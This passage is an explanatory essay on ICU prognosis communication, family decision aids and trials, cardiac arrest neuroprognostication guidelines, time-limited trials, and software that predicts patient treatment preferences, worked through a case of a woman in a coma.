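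The intensive care version follows one patient over time. Fritz, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Best Case/Worst Case Communication Tool for Trauma Intensive Care Units*, describe how teams use it on their daily rounds:

1. The team leader names any major event of the past 24 hours.
2. She describes the best and worst cases under the current treatment.
3. A colleague adds them to a chart near the patient's room. If an event has changed the best case, the star moves. If nothing important has happened, it stays where it was.
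4. Any member of the team can then use the chart with the family, beginning with "Here's what we are hoping for" and "Here's what we are worried about".

On the back of the chart is a space for the family to write what the patient enjoys.

A prediction can influence the chart even if no number appears on it, because the best case is the most favourable *plausible* outcome and the doctor decides what is plausible. If the predicted chance of waking were 20%, most physicians would draw a best case in which the woman wakes. If it were 1%, some would leave waking out, and the daughter would never learn that it was possible.

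Fritz and colleagues saw a cruder mistake when teams first used the tool. Some clinicians said the best case was for the family to agree to comfort care. They took "best" to mean the outcome they approved of, and the trainers had to correct them.

Decision aids let relatives work through the information before they meet the doctor. *Development and usability testing of a Web-based decision aid for families* (Cox, Wysham and colleagues, 2015) describes one for relatives of patients who have spent at least ten days on a ventilator. Staff enter the five facts used to calculate the ProVent score. The relative reads about ventilators, the treatment options and how to understand a prognosis, and answers questions about the patient's values. She sees the estimated chance of death within a year only after touching several parts of the screen, reading a warning and confirming that she is ready. The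 aid offers three goals: survival with every treatment, survival without prolonged life support, and comfort. It then produces a summary to take to the family meeting.

Thirty relatives in a hospital waiting room tried the tool with an invented patient, generally spending 15 to 20 minutes on it. They gave it an average usability score of 80 out of 100, though those aged 56 and over gave it 73. One complained that it "doesn't make decision for you".

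The daughter couldn't use this aid, because her mother has been on a ventilator for only three days and ProVent predicts whether patients survive, not whether they wake up. An aid for severe brain injury has to explain several kinds of survival, from independence to permanent unconsciousness, and give a probability for each if a trustworthy estimate exists. Researchers have piloted one for relatives of these patients, but a pilot mainly tests whether families will use an aid and is too small to show whether their decisions then match the patient's wishes.

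### One conversation about the woman in the coma

Suppose the physician uses Best Case/Worst Case. She has examined the patient again that morning and checked whether any sedatives remain in the patient's system. She starts the conversation with the back of the chart and asks the daughter what her mother is like.

The daughter says that her mother sings in a choir, looks after two grandchildren on Fridays and hates being fussed over. After a friend's stroke, her mother said that she could manage in a wheelchair but wouldn't want to live if she didn't know her family. The physician asks how much her mother would go through for a chance of getting back to her family. "She'd put up with a lot for those children," the daughter says. The physician writes down this answer and what her mother said after the friend's stroke, then reads both back to the daughter.

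She then asks whether the daughter would like to hear what the doctors expect, including numbers, and the daughter says yes. "I'm worried that your mother will not wake up," the physician says. "When I say wake up, I mean open her eyes and be able to answer you." She waits until the daughter is ready to go on.

"A computer program has compared her test results with those of earlier patients. It estimates her chance of waking at about 6 in 100. Before I saw that, I would have said about 20 in 100. Either estimate could be wrong. Doctors stopped treatment for many of those earlier patients, so nobody knows how many of them would have woken."

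She draws two lines and fills them in as she talks.

| | Continue treatment for now | Stop, and keep her comfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | She wakes in the next week or two, spends months in rehabilitation and comes home with some memory problems | She dies peacefully with her family beside her |
| Most likely | She doesn't wake, and we face this decision again | She dies within hours or days |
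| Worst case | She lives for months or years without knowing anyone | She is breathless until the medicines work, and she was one of those who would have woken |

The physician asks the daughter what she has understood, and corrects her belief that "coming home" meant her mother would come home as she was before. Then the physician makes a recommendation: "You told me your mother would put up with a lot for a chance of being with her grandchildren again, so I recommend that we continue for now and repeat the tests. You also told me she wouldn't want to live without knowing you. If the tests still look like this, I expect to recommend stopping. Does that sound like her?" They agree on a day to decide again.

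The same two numbers could support the opposite recommendation for a different patient. If the mother had watched her husband spend his last months on a ventilator and had told her daughter never to let that happen to her, even for a fair chance of recovery, the physician could recommend comfort care that afternoon.

Suppose the physician had instead opened with, "The computer gives your mother a 6% chance. Do you want us to continue?" The daughter wouldn't know what the 6% was a chance of, and like many surrogates she might believe the real chance was higher. She would probably ask how a computer can know, and the physician, whose own estimate was 20% an hour earlier, would end up defending the program. The physician would also have asked what the daughter wants, rather than what her mother would want. They could argue about the number for half an hour without mentioning the choir or the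 grandchildren.

### What the trials found

PARTNER, published in 2018, is the best-known trial of a programme that changed how a whole ICU team talked with families. Five ICUs in Pittsburgh began with usual care and switched to the programme one after another, in random order. Four to six nurses in each unit took a 12-hour course in which they practised difficult conversations with actors (Andersen, Chang and colleagues, 2024, *Impact of a family support intervention on hospitalization costs and hospital readmissions*). The nurses then met families every day and arranged a meeting with the doctors within 48 hours of enrolment and another every five to seven days.

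The trial included 1,420 patients who could not make their own decisions. Patients could qualify after four days on a ventilator, or if the physician estimated at least a 40% chance of death in hospital or of severe lasting disability. A prediction could therefore determine whether a family got the extra support, even though the programme did not focus on numerical predictions.

Christopher Cox led a trial of the web-based decision aid, *Effects of a Personalized Web-Based Decision Aid for Surrogate Decision Makers* (2019). The trial randomised the surrogates of 277 patients in 13 ICUs to receive either the aid or ordinary information before a family meeting. The main question was whether the aid would bring surrogates' and clinicians' estimates of one-year survival closer together.

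*Nurse-Led Family Support Intervention for Families of Critically Ill Patients* (Naef, Jeitziner and colleagues, 2025) reports the most recent large trial, FICUS, which included 885 relatives in 16 Swiss ICUs. In half of the units, specially trained family nurses supported relatives from admission until after the patient left the ICU. A typical family had 11 contacts, lasting about four hours in total.

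The table gives the programme or decision-aid group first and usual care second.

| | PARTNER | Web-based decision aid | FICUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of communication | 69.1 and 62.7 out of 100 | No difference | 3.82 and 3.45 out of 5 |
| Family distress | Anxiety and depression at six months: 11.7 and 12.0 out of 42 | No difference | Still under study |
| Length of stay | ICU: 6.7 and 7.4 days | No difference | Not a trial outcome |
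| Agreement with the patient's wishes | Surrogates rated care as slightly more patient-centred | 43% of surrogates who used the aid favoured more aggressive treatment than they said the patient would want | Not measured |

Both nurse-led programmes improved families' ratings of communication. The gain was small in PARTNER but large enough for families to notice in FICUS. Overall satisfaction in FICUS rose by only 2.4 points out of 100, possibly because more patients in the support group died in the ICU (19.9%, compared with 13.2%). Naef and colleagues cite research in which relatives of patients who died reported higher satisfaction than relatives of survivors.

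In PARTNER, better conversations did not noticeably reduce families' distress, perhaps because a daughter who understands that her mother is dying grieves as much as one who doesn't.

The results for length of stay need more careful interpretation. In PARTNER, patients who died spent 4.4 days in the ICU with the programme and 6.8 without it, while survivors' stays were about the same length in both groups. *Association of Surrogate Decision-making Interventions for Critically Ill Adults* found the same pattern across 13 trials with 10,453 patients. The interventions shortened ICU stays by two days among patients who died and had no clear effect on overall mortality.

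But more patients in the PARTNER trial died in hospital with the programme (36.0%) than without it (28.5%), according to NIHR Evidence's *Supporting families of those in intensive care improved family satisfaction*. By six months, death rates no longer differed between the groups. The simplest explanation is that some patients who would have died within months anyway died sooner, after their families chose comfort care. Douglas White, who led the trial, took this view. The Hospitalist quotes him as concluding that the programme let surrogates move to comfort care "when doing so aligned with the patient's values".

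That may well be right, but it is an inference. Stays before death would be shorter if families had understood their relatives' wishes better, but also if more frequent meetings had persuaded families to stop treatment earlier than the patient would have wanted. The patients in the programme group were older and sicker from the start, and the researchers could only partly adjust for this. A real difference of about five percentage points in six-month mortality could also have gone unnoticed in a trial of this size.

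Lower costs can't settle the question either. Andersen and colleagues report typical hospital costs of $26,529 per patient with the programme and $32,105 without it, with the largest savings among patients who died. The programme cost about $170 per patient. Cost data were missing for nearly half of the usual-care patients because the hospitals introduced their accounting system partway through the trial. More encouragingly, among patients who survived and whose surrogates answered a follow-up call, 34.9% of those in the programme returned to an acute hospital within six months, compared with 45.1% of the others.

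The decision-aid trial came closest to measuring whether choices matched the patient's wishes. In it, 43% of surrogates favoured more aggressive treatment than they had just said the patient would want. In Relias Media's *Unexpected Findings on Web-Based Tool for ICU Surrogates*, Cox says that families disregarded the aid's values-based treatment recommendation in more than half of cases.

Some of these families may have had good reasons, since a few answers on a screen can't capture everything a daughter knows about her mother. Others may have been unable to choose what they believed the patient wanted. According to 2 Minute Medicine, the researchers also considered whether surrogates distrusted the tool or received it late, or whether nobody used it properly in the meeting that followed. The tool may also have dealt too much with facts and too little with feelings.

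The aid hardly changed what surrogates expected, either. Afterwards, those who had used it typically estimated an 86% chance of one-year survival, compared with 92.5% in the other group, and the difference could easily be random. The model's typical estimate was 56%, and the physicians' was 50%. So the families who saw a computed prognosis for their own relative showed little sign of deferring to it. Doctors may be at risk of automation bias, but if the model was right, these families made the opposite mistake and gave its estimate too little weight.

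Decisional conflict fell only 0.4 points more among surrogates who used the computer-based guide, with a confidence interval that starts at zero, yet Duke Health, Cox's own institution, announced that the guide "can help families feel less conflicted". Rosielle (2019), a palliative care doctor, argues in his commentary *Decision-Making in the ICU* that the trial should convince doctors that a lack of good information is not what is wrong with ICU decisions. PARTNER changed who talked to families and how often, and it improved communication, which is consistent with his view. But PARTNER's families also received information, and nobody has compared the two approaches directly.

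There is so far no evidence from families about Best Case/Worst Case in intensive care. Fritz and colleagues introduced it at eight American trauma centres and estimate that it reached 1,354 of 1,849 eligible patients. In interviews, clinicians said families were less shocked by bad news because they had watched the best case get worse from day to day. One nurse said relatives no longer reacted with alarm when someone proposed a tracheostomy (a breathing tube through the neck), because it had been on the chart as a possibility for days.

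These are the impressions of people who had used the tool, and the researchers had no access to families' own accounts. The full study will also assess the quality of communication, clinicians' moral distress and length of stay, according to PlainTrial's copy of the trial's registry entry, *A Communication Tool to Improve Communication in the ICU*. Its estimated completion date is 31 December 2026.

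How long hospitals keep using the tool may matter as much as whether it works. It took one or two minutes per patient, but an attending physician with 21 patients reported skipping it that day. Twelve months later, seven of the eight centres had stopped using the chart, though clinicians at four of those seven still talked to families about best and worst cases. At some centres, staff filled in the chart without discussing it with anyone, saw no benefit, and concluded that the tool didn't work.

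Researchers in this field have often measured outcomes that are easy to count. In *Communication tools for end-of-life decision-making in the intensive care unit*, Oczkowski, Chung and colleagues (2016) set out to review how structured tools affect documented discussions, documented resuscitation orders and decisions to withdraw treatment. A tool could increase all three without bringing any decision closer to what the patient wanted.

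There is even less useful research on AI in these conversations. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and colleagues (2026), in *AI and shared decision-making*, selected 78 studies from all of medicine (66 according to their abstract), of which only six were experiments. They list neglect of the patient's preferences among the main risks, along with poor communication and a failure to involve users in designing the systems.

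### Should the doctor recommend?

In the conversation above, the physician recommended a course of action to the daughter. The 2012 survey found that most American intensivists approve of making such recommendations. It was sent to a nationally representative sample of 1,000 critical care physicians, and 66% replied. Their reports of what they did in practice varied widely, according to NEJM Clinician.

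A recommendation can relieve a surrogate of some of the responsibility. Without one, the daughter may feel that she alone decided whether her mother died. She also lacks the physician's experience of what weeks on a ventilator are like. Giorgetti and colleagues cite a proposal for "benevolent coaching", based on the observation that some patients look for more directive guidance from a doctor they trust. *Nudging Clinicians to Promote Serious Illness Communication for Critically Ill Patients* notes that guidelines ask ICU clinicians to consider the prognosis and, when it is poor, offer a comfort-focused alternative. Clinicians who offer the alternative must still decide whether to recommend it.

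The main objection is that a doctor's recommendation can reflect the model's prediction without the family knowing. Zahuranec's experiment showed that one sentence with a computed prognosis changed what doctors recommended. A physician who has seen the 6% prediction might say, "I think we should let her go," and the daughter would assume this judgement came from examining her mother. She might have disputed a computer's estimate, as the families in the decision-aid trial in effect did, but she has much less reason to question a doctor she trusts.

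Refusing to recommend wouldn't remove the problem, because the prediction can still affect the physician's tone, the options she mentions and the best case she draws. It seems better for her to tell the patient that she consulted a model, what it predicted and what she thought beforehand. Patients may be comfortable with this. In a study summarised by Giorgetti and colleagues, people who had undergone bowel surgery saw a predictive system as an adviser and wanted the surgeon to be free to depart from it.

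When the physician names the value behind her recommendation, the daughter can check it. She knows whether her mother would put up with a lot for her grandchildren, even though she can't tell whether the 6% estimate is accurate. The physician can also test herself by asking what she would recommend if the daughter had described her mother differently. If she would recommend the same thing for every patient with a 6% chance, she is basing the recommendation on the number and not on what the patient values.

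This test doesn't catch everything. The daughter reported that her mother would endure a lot for a chance of recovery but would not want to live without knowing her family, and these wishes can favor different decisions. A physician who believes the 6% may give more weight to the second wish, and one who believes 20% may give more weight to the first. Each could name a value the patient really held and sincerely think she was following the patient. The physician can partly address this by asking the daughter, before recommending anything, which wish her mother would put first.

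All of these methods also assume that people choose better when they think more carefully. Rubin, Buehler and colleagues tested this assumption in a randomised trial, *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support*. The decision-aid trial gives some reason to question the assumption, because surrogates who had worked through the patient's values step by step still often made choices that did not match them. If the daughter says on the first day, "She would hate this," and by the fifth day has reasoned her way to continuing, her later answer is not necessarily closer to what her mother would say. She may understand the chances better, or she may have used the five days to find reasons not to lose her mother. The physician can remind her of what she said on the first day and ask what has changed.

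## What can be done when the prediction is too uncertain to act on?

The physician and the daughter have agreed to continue treatment, repeat the tests and decide again on a set day. Their plan combines the two main responses to an uncertain prediction, waiting for better evidence and treating for an agreed period. For the plan to work, the physician needs to know how long to wait, which results would be clear enough to decide on, and what to do if the results are still unclear.

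### What stopping in the first three days may cost

Much of the case for waiting comes from *Association of early withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (2016), a study of cardiac arrest by Elmer and colleagues. They wanted to know what would have happened to patients whose doctors stopped treatment within 72 hours because they expected severe brain damage. Using data from a large trial of cardiac arrest treatment, they worked in four steps:

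1. They calculated how likely each patient was to have treatment withdrawn early, given the facts recorded beforehand.
2. They matched patients who had early withdrawal with patients who had seemed equally likely to have it but stayed on treatment.
3. They used the outcomes of the patients who stayed on treatment to predict outcomes for the others.
4. They combined the result with national figures on cardiac arrest.

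Graham reports the answer. About 26% of the patients with early withdrawal would have survived, and 64% of those survivors would have had moderate disability at worst. For the United States, this comes to about 2,300 deaths a year, including nearly 1,500 people who would have recovered well. (Graham applies the figures to brain injury in general, but the study covered only cardiac arrest.)

The 26% figure may be too high because, as in TRACK-TBI, the patients who stayed on treatment may have been less badly injured in unrecorded ways. It is also hard to reconcile with Elmer's 2025 review, in which at least one specialist put the chance of recovery at 10% or more in only 14% of deaths. But that review covered a single expert centre, which may have stopped treatment early only in clearer cases, and the specialists may have been too pessimistic. Even if the true national figure were a quarter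 of the estimate, more than 500 people a year would be dying because their doctors didn't wait.

### The European rule after cardiac arrest

The current European guideline, Nolan, Sandroni and colleagues' *European Resuscitation Council and European Society of Intensive Care Medicine Guidelines 2025* (2025), applies to patients who are not yet awake and obeying commands 72 hours after their heartbeat returned. Doctors may do most of the tests earlier but should not draw a conclusion before then. The woman is on her third day, so 72 hours may not have passed.

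Doctors must first rule out other reasons for the coma, such as sedatives, muscle relaxants, low body temperature, very low blood pressure or sepsis. For sedatives, Nolan and colleagues suggest waiting five half-lives (a half-life is the time the body takes to clear half of a drug). Propofol, a short-acting sedative, has a half-life of up to 4.7 hours, so doctors would wait about a day. Other sedatives can take much longer to clear, especially if the patient's kidneys or liver are failing.

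The doctors then look for six signs. The last column of the table comes partly from *Neuroprognostication in unconscious patients after cardiac arrest*, a review of how the tests change over time.

| Sign of a poor outcome | When it counts | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the pupils nor the corneas react | From 72 hours | Sedatives; pupils too small to judge by eye |
| No signal in the cortex, on either side, after a pulse at the wrist | From 24 hours | Electrical noise from muscles |
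| An EEG that is almost flat, or flat with bursts of activity | After 24 hours | Sedatives; differences between readers |
| More than 60 micrograms per litre of neuron-specific enolase, a protein from dying nerve cells, in the blood | At 48 or 72 hours | Damaged red blood cells, which also release it |
| Continuous jerking of the whole body for at least 30 minutes | Within 72 hours | Shivering or tremor |
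| Widespread damage on a brain scan | MRI ideally on days 2 to 7 | Scanning too early; no standard way to measure damage |

A poor outcome is likely if the patient has at least two of these signs. One is never enough, because every test is sometimes wrong. In a study of 845 patients whose hospitals read their own EEGs, the third sign had a false positive rate of 7%, though the rate is usually close to zero in specialist studies. Neither the 6% predicted for the woman nor her physician's estimate of 20% counts as a sign.

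Waiting can make some tests less sensitive. *Neuroprognostication in unconscious patients after cardiac arrest* reports that EEG patterns that predict a poor outcome appear in about half of patients with poor outcomes at 12 hours, but in only 20% at 36 hours and 10% after a week. A hospital that first records an EEG on day five may therefore see a harmless-looking pattern in a patient with severe brain damage. Some hospitals lack the tests altogether. *Implementation of locally processed neuron-specific enolase is associated with improved guideline-concordant neuroprognostication*, a before-and-after study, found that doctors followed the guideline more closely once their own laboratory could measure this protein.

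The evidence for requiring two signs is good. Three studies with 1,791 patients in total tested the 2021 version of the rule and found no false positives, with a confidence interval for the false positive rate reaching 3.7%. In one of these, a Korean study, doctors withdrew treatment from only 12 patients (0.9%), so withdrawals could have hidden only a few false positives.

Many clinicians want more certainty than that. In a survey of 640 healthcare providers, 51% said that predictions used to justify stopping treatment should have a false positive rate of no more than 0.1%. To demonstrate such a low rate, researchers would need to test about 3,000 patients who recovered and find no false positives. The 2025 version of the rule also covers patients with better movement than the 2021 version did. Nolan and colleagues cite one study in which this change produced no extra false positives, but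 the three earlier studies tested the narrower 2021 version.

### When the signs conflict, or there are too few

The 2021 rule left almost half of patients with an indeterminate prognosis, and 21% of these patients recovered. To shrink this group, the 2025 guideline adds four signs of possible recovery: pulling away from pain or reaching towards it, a normal level of the nerve-cell protein, a continuous EEG without abnormal discharges, and an MRI without the typical damage. Among patients who didn't meet the rule for a poor outcome, more than 60% of those with at least one good sign had a favourable outcome at six months. Among those with two good signs and no bad ones, more than 80% did.

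Some patients have both a good sign and a bad one. In one study, 33 of 104 such patients (32%) recovered well. In another, 11% recovered, compared with 3% of patients who had a bad sign and no good one. The 32% and 11% rates are too far apart to give a family a reliable number, but both are high enough that stopping treatment because of the bad sign would be reckless. The doctors should look for a mistake and repeat the assessment. For example, if a protein level is nearly normal, they should suspect an error in any test that points to severe damage.

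If the signs are inconclusive, Nolan and colleagues advise doctors to keep observing the patient and examine her again. Most patients who wake do so within three or four days, but some take much longer. Three studies defined late awakeners as patients who woke at least 48 hours after their sedation stopped, and put the share of late awakeners at 22%, 29% and 34%. The last patient to wake in each study did so after 11, 12 and 23 days. Between 73% and 90% of late awakeners had a good neurological outcome, but these figures are little help in predicting the outcome of a patient who is still in a coma. Lingering sedatives probably explain some of the delay, since late awakening was more common in patients with kidney failure and in those given midazolam, a longer-acting sedative.

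Suppose the woman has no sedatives left in her blood on day five. Her pupils react and the electrical pulse at her wrist produces a signal in her cortex, but her EEG shows the flat-with-bursts pattern. She has one bad sign and none of the four good ones, so her prognosis is indeterminate. The 3% from one study and the 21% from the older indeterminate group both come from patients somewhat like her, and the model's 6% and the physician's 20% both fall between those figures. Under the rule, it is too early to conclude anything, but the rule can't determine whether the model's estimate or the physician's was better.

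### What the American guidance adds

The American Heart Association's *Part 11* (2025) also separates signs of a good outcome from signs of a poor one. It starts from the same international evidence review as the Europeans but differs from them on neurofilament light chain, another protein from damaged nerve cells. *Part 11* says that doctors may consider a high level, alongside other tests, in support of a poor prognosis.

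Nolan and colleagues advise against using the protein for now, even though it has outperformed the older one in studies, because there is no agreed threshold for a high level. At 48 hours, the thresholds that gave no false positives ranged from 330 to 4,660 picograms per millilitre. A level of 1,000 would be a bad sign by one study's threshold but not by another's, so the European caution seems justified. *Post-Cardiac Arrest*, from the critical care newsletter PulmCCM, criticises the Americans for providing a list of prognostic factors where the Europeans provide an algorithm. With only a list, each doctor has to decide how many bad results are enough.

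In 2015, the Neurocritical Care Society recommended that doctors observe patients with devastating brain injuries for up to 72 hours when considering whether to limit treatment. Graham thinks 72 hours is usually too short. He cites a study of 189 people with head injuries who arrived at hospital with the lowest possible coma score. Six months later, 13% of them had a good functional outcome.

### The risk of waiting too long

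Some doctors and families have a serious reason not to wait. In the first days after a brain injury, the patient usually depends on machines and drugs, and will die if doctors stop them. A week or two later, she may be breathing on her own but still unconscious. There is then no ventilator to stop, and her family may have to wait for an infection that doctors can leave untreated. Graham calls the early period the "window of opportunity", and believes that fear of missing it drives many early withdrawals. The woman in the coma told her daughter that she wouldn't want to live without knowing her family, so surviving unconscious is the outcome she wanted to avoid.

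Graham proposes treating intensively at first and stopping later if the patient doesn't recover to a level she would accept. This can include stopping artificial nutrition and hydration, which he regards as medical treatments that a surrogate may refuse like any other. If the family can still refuse these in the second month, they lose much less by waiting through the first week.

The argument is sound where law and custom allow doctors to stop tube feeding, but Graham acknowledges that stopping it can require long court proceedings in some places, and that families may find it much harder than turning off a ventilator. A daughter who could agree to turn off a ventilator may be unable to agree to stop tube feeding. The physician should therefore find out what would be possible in practice at her hospital before promising the daughter that they can always stop later.

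### One doctor for the prognosis, another for the recommendation

A doctor who already thinks that treatment should stop may read an unclear test result as a bad one. Nolan and colleagues recommend discussing the neurological prognosis separately from whether to withdraw treatment, because that decision also depends on the patient's age, other illnesses, organ function and preferences. The Resuscitation Council UK gives British hospitals the same advice.

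Two current trials go further and divide the work between people. *Fever management with or without a temperature control device* (Holgersson, Niemelä and colleagues, 2025) describes TEMP-CARE, which compares two ways of managing fever after cardiac arrest. *Continuous deep sedation versus minimal sedation after cardiac arrest and resuscitation (SED‐CARE)* (Ceric, Dankiewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that compares deep and minimal sedation. Both trials are part of a larger project that plans to enrol 3,500 patients and randomly assign each one in both comparisons.

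In TEMP-CARE, a physician experienced in this kind of prognosis assesses every patient who is still in intensive care and not obeying commands 72 hours after entering the trial. This physician doesn't know which treatment the patient received, and gives a prognosis but no recommendation about withdrawing life-sustaining treatment. Before that assessment, the treating team is not allowed to stop life-sustaining treatment because they expect a poor neurological outcome. They may stop earlier if they learn of an advance directive or an advanced illness that rules out further treatment, or if irreversible failure of several organs makes continuing unethical.

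In SED-CARE, the physician doesn't know the trial arm. This matters because sedation can make both the examination and the EEG look worse. If the physician knew that a patient had been deeply sedated, she might excuse a bad result she would otherwise take seriously, and treatment would then be withdrawn more often in the other arm. The deep sedation ends after 36 hours, which normally leaves enough time for propofol to clear before the assessment. But the physician still has to check for leftover sedatives, and she may guess the trial arm in doing so.

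These rules exist to keep the trials fair, and nobody is testing whether they lead to better decisions. The physician who makes the prognosis sees the same scans and EEGs as everyone else, so she could make the same mistakes. And a treating team that hears "poor outcome likely" from an expert may still take it as a recommendation.

Still, a hospital could use the idea cheaply. A second physician could assess the woman in the coma without seeing the model's 6% or hearing what the first physician hopes to do. The second physician would report only which signs are present and whether the prognosis is poor, favourable or indeterminate. The first physician would then discuss with the daughter what to do. A small hospital with only one suitable specialist might have to arrange the second assessment by video.

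### Treating for an agreed period

While clinicians wait for tests, treatment can easily continue each day because nobody stopped it the day before. A time-limited trial sets an end date. The patient's response by then informs the choice between continuing treatment, moving to comfort care and extending the trial, according to *Defining the Time-Limited Trial for Patients with Critical Illness*, an American Thoracic Society workshop report (Kruser, Ashana and colleagues, 2024).

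On day three, the physician and the daughter could agree on the following plan.

| Part of the plan | What they agree |
|---|---|
| Goal | She wakes and can recognise and answer her family |
| Length | Seven more days of full treatment |
| Signs of improvement | She obeys a simple request, or begins to pull away from pain or reach towards it |
| Signs of decline | Two of the six bad signs once 72 hours have passed, or another organ fails |
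| Review | The afternoon of day ten, with the same physician and nurse, or sooner if she declines |
| If she improves | Continue, and set a new goal for her recovery |
| If she declines | The physician recommends comfort care |
| If neither happens | Extend once, to a new date, if the daughter thinks her mother would accept it |

The goal of the trial comes from what the mother said after her friend's stroke. A vague goal like "see how she does" would be worse, because the physician could call the trial a success if her blood pressure improved, while the daughter was waiting for her to speak. The physician and daughter also need to agree on whether staff should attempt CPR if the mother's heart stops again, and on what they will do if she can breathe without the ventilator by day ten but hasn't woken.

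Seven days is partly a medical choice, because it leaves time for sedatives to clear, for an MRI and for repeated examinations, though some patients in the studies of late awakening woke after day ten. The choice also depends on the mother's values. She would "put up with a lot" for her grandchildren, whereas another patient might accept three days at most. Graham discusses an invented patient whose chance of a good recovery rises from 10% to 25% with intensive treatment, and argues that the gain justifies the suffering only if the patient would think so. For some patients no gain would be enough, and their surrogates should refuse the trial.

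The team must also treat her fully during the trial. If they quietly limit her treatment because they expect her to die, they will learn little from a decline on day eight about whether she could have recovered.

The main evidence that time-limited trials change care comes from Chang, Neville and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Time-Limited Trials Among Critically Ill Patients With Advanced Medical Illnesses*. They trained clinicians in three public hospitals in Los Angeles to use these trials as the default for patients who seemed unlikely to benefit from intensive care, then compared 113 patients from before the training with 96 from after it.

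| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Had a formal family meeting | 60.2% | 95.8% |
| Median stay in the ICU | 8.7 days | 7.4 days |
| Received mechanical ventilation | 85.8% | 72.9% |
| Died in hospital | 58.4% | 58.3% |

Doctors also talked more often about the patient's values, the risks and benefits of treatment, and the signs that would show improvement. The longest stays shortened most. Before the training, a quarter of patients stayed more than 18.3 days, and afterwards a quarter stayed more than 11.5 days.

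Mortality didn't rise, which is reassuring, but the groups were so small that the study could have missed a real difference of up to about 13 percentage points in either direction. The hospitals had no comparison group over the same period, so other changes could explain some of the results. Most of the patients had advanced illnesses, and a coma after cardiac arrest raises different questions about timing. The workshop report by Kruser and colleagues used the views of 100 people from different professions and backgrounds to list 16 elements of a proper trial, which should help later studies test the same thing. It did not measure whether patients or families do better.

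A week of treatment for the woman in the coma could keep another patient waiting in the emergency department, but Chang's results suggest that a trial with a fixed review date may free beds sooner than treatment without one. Graham argues that doctors shouldn't weigh their own patient's interests against those of possible future patients. He adds that intensive treatment of a 20-year-old with a severe head injury costs society less over a lifetime than routine care, at $1,264,000 against $1,361,000. The difference is smaller than the margin of error on either figure, and a lifetime saving doesn't free a bed tonight. If the unit is full, the hospital needs a fair and open rule for all its patients. Without one, the physician may shorten the trial and tell the daughter that the reason is medical.

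A physician who is already certain that the woman will never wake may propose a seven-day trial so that the daughter can get used to the idea. Giving a family time is kind, but calling it a trial is dishonest if the result can't change the recommendation. A team that dreads the conversation may also keep extending the trial. The physician can guard against both problems by writing down on day three which findings would make her recommend continuing treatment and which would make her recommend stopping. If she can't think of any that would make her recommend continuing, she should tell the daughter so that day.

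## Should software also predict what the patient would want?

The woman in the coma couldn't say what she wanted, so her physician asked her daughter, who remembered what her mother had said after a friend's stroke. Some researchers think software could help too, by predicting which treatment the patient would choose. A Dutch team has built a system that instead predicts what other intensive care doctors would do. Both kinds of software predict choices rather than outcomes, and it is harder to say what makes such a prediction correct.

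### How often relatives guess right

An unconscious patient can't say whether her surrogate's decision matches her wishes, so researchers question people who can still answer. They describe an illness, such as a stroke that leaves someone in a coma on a ventilator, and ask each person which treatments she would want. Separately, they ask her surrogate to predict her answers.

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler pooled 16 such studies in 2006. The studies covered 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 paired answers, mostly about treatment needed to save or sustain life (*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*). Surrogates were right 68% of the time (*Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*). They did better on scenarios about the patient's current health (79%) than on those about dementia (58%), which are closer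 to what the daughter faces. A newer review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a median accuracy of 71% and a range of 33% to 100%.

These percentages can be misleading. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surrogates predicted whether 200 patients would want a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke, and 96% were right. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so always guessing "yes" would have been right more often. Across all four scenarios, surrogates and patients agreed 76.5% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance), ranged only from −0.02 to 0.18.

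Talking about preferences beforehand seems to help less than one would hope. The 2006 review found no benefit from a single informal conversation. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites research in which such discussions only made surrogates less likely to say they didn't know. Surrogates may therefore be more confident after such a conversation without being more accurate.

Some surrogates may not be trying to predict the patient's choice. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. Surrogates' own priorities can also differ from the patient's. In *End-of-life care values and treatment preferences among Japanese breast cancer patients*, 37% of patients and 52% of relatives gave priority to living longer, while 88%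 of patients and 65% of relatives gave priority to independence in daily life. Relatives who decided by their own priorities would tend to choose more treatment than these patients wanted.

### Strangers' answers or the patient's own words

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes the large survey it would need. Participants would report their age, education, religion, health, values and relevant experiences, and say which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations. A statistical model would learn which characteristics go with which choices, and could then use an incapacitated patient's characteristics to estimate how likely that patient would be to want a particular treatment.

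*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version called the P4. It would be a large language model fine-tuned, or trained further, on a smaller set of texts by or about one person, such as emails, blog posts, past treatment decisions and answers to questionnaires about her values. If she could no longer answer questions, her relatives could answer for her. Developers could give medical information more weight than, say, her shopping history by repeating the medical information more often during training.

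The P4 would estimate what the patient would want, how certain she would be, and how much she would want her family involved. For the woman in the coma, Rid and Wendler's predictor might use her age and religion, while the P4 might also use an email she wrote about her friend's stroke.

Researchers would test either predictor much as they test surrogates, by comparing its predictions with the answers of people who can still decide. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, suggest also studying people who are close to losing capacity. The predictor would use only earlier data, and researchers would compare its prediction with what each person said shortly before losing capacity and, where possible, after recovering. Even this can't show what someone would have wanted while unconscious. *Predicting patient reported outcome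 measures* notes that there is no ground truth once a patient has lost capacity.

### About 70% accuracy, and what it is worth

Nobody has yet finished and formally tested the P4 that Earp and colleagues proposed, but there are results from simpler systems. The developers in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey on ageing to predict whether each would want CPR if their heart stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used facts likely to be in medical records, and a third added richer information about personal preferences. The best accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models did better than the participants' own partners. (Two of the developers, Starke and Jox, had earlier published doubts about the P4, as Earp and colleagues point out.)

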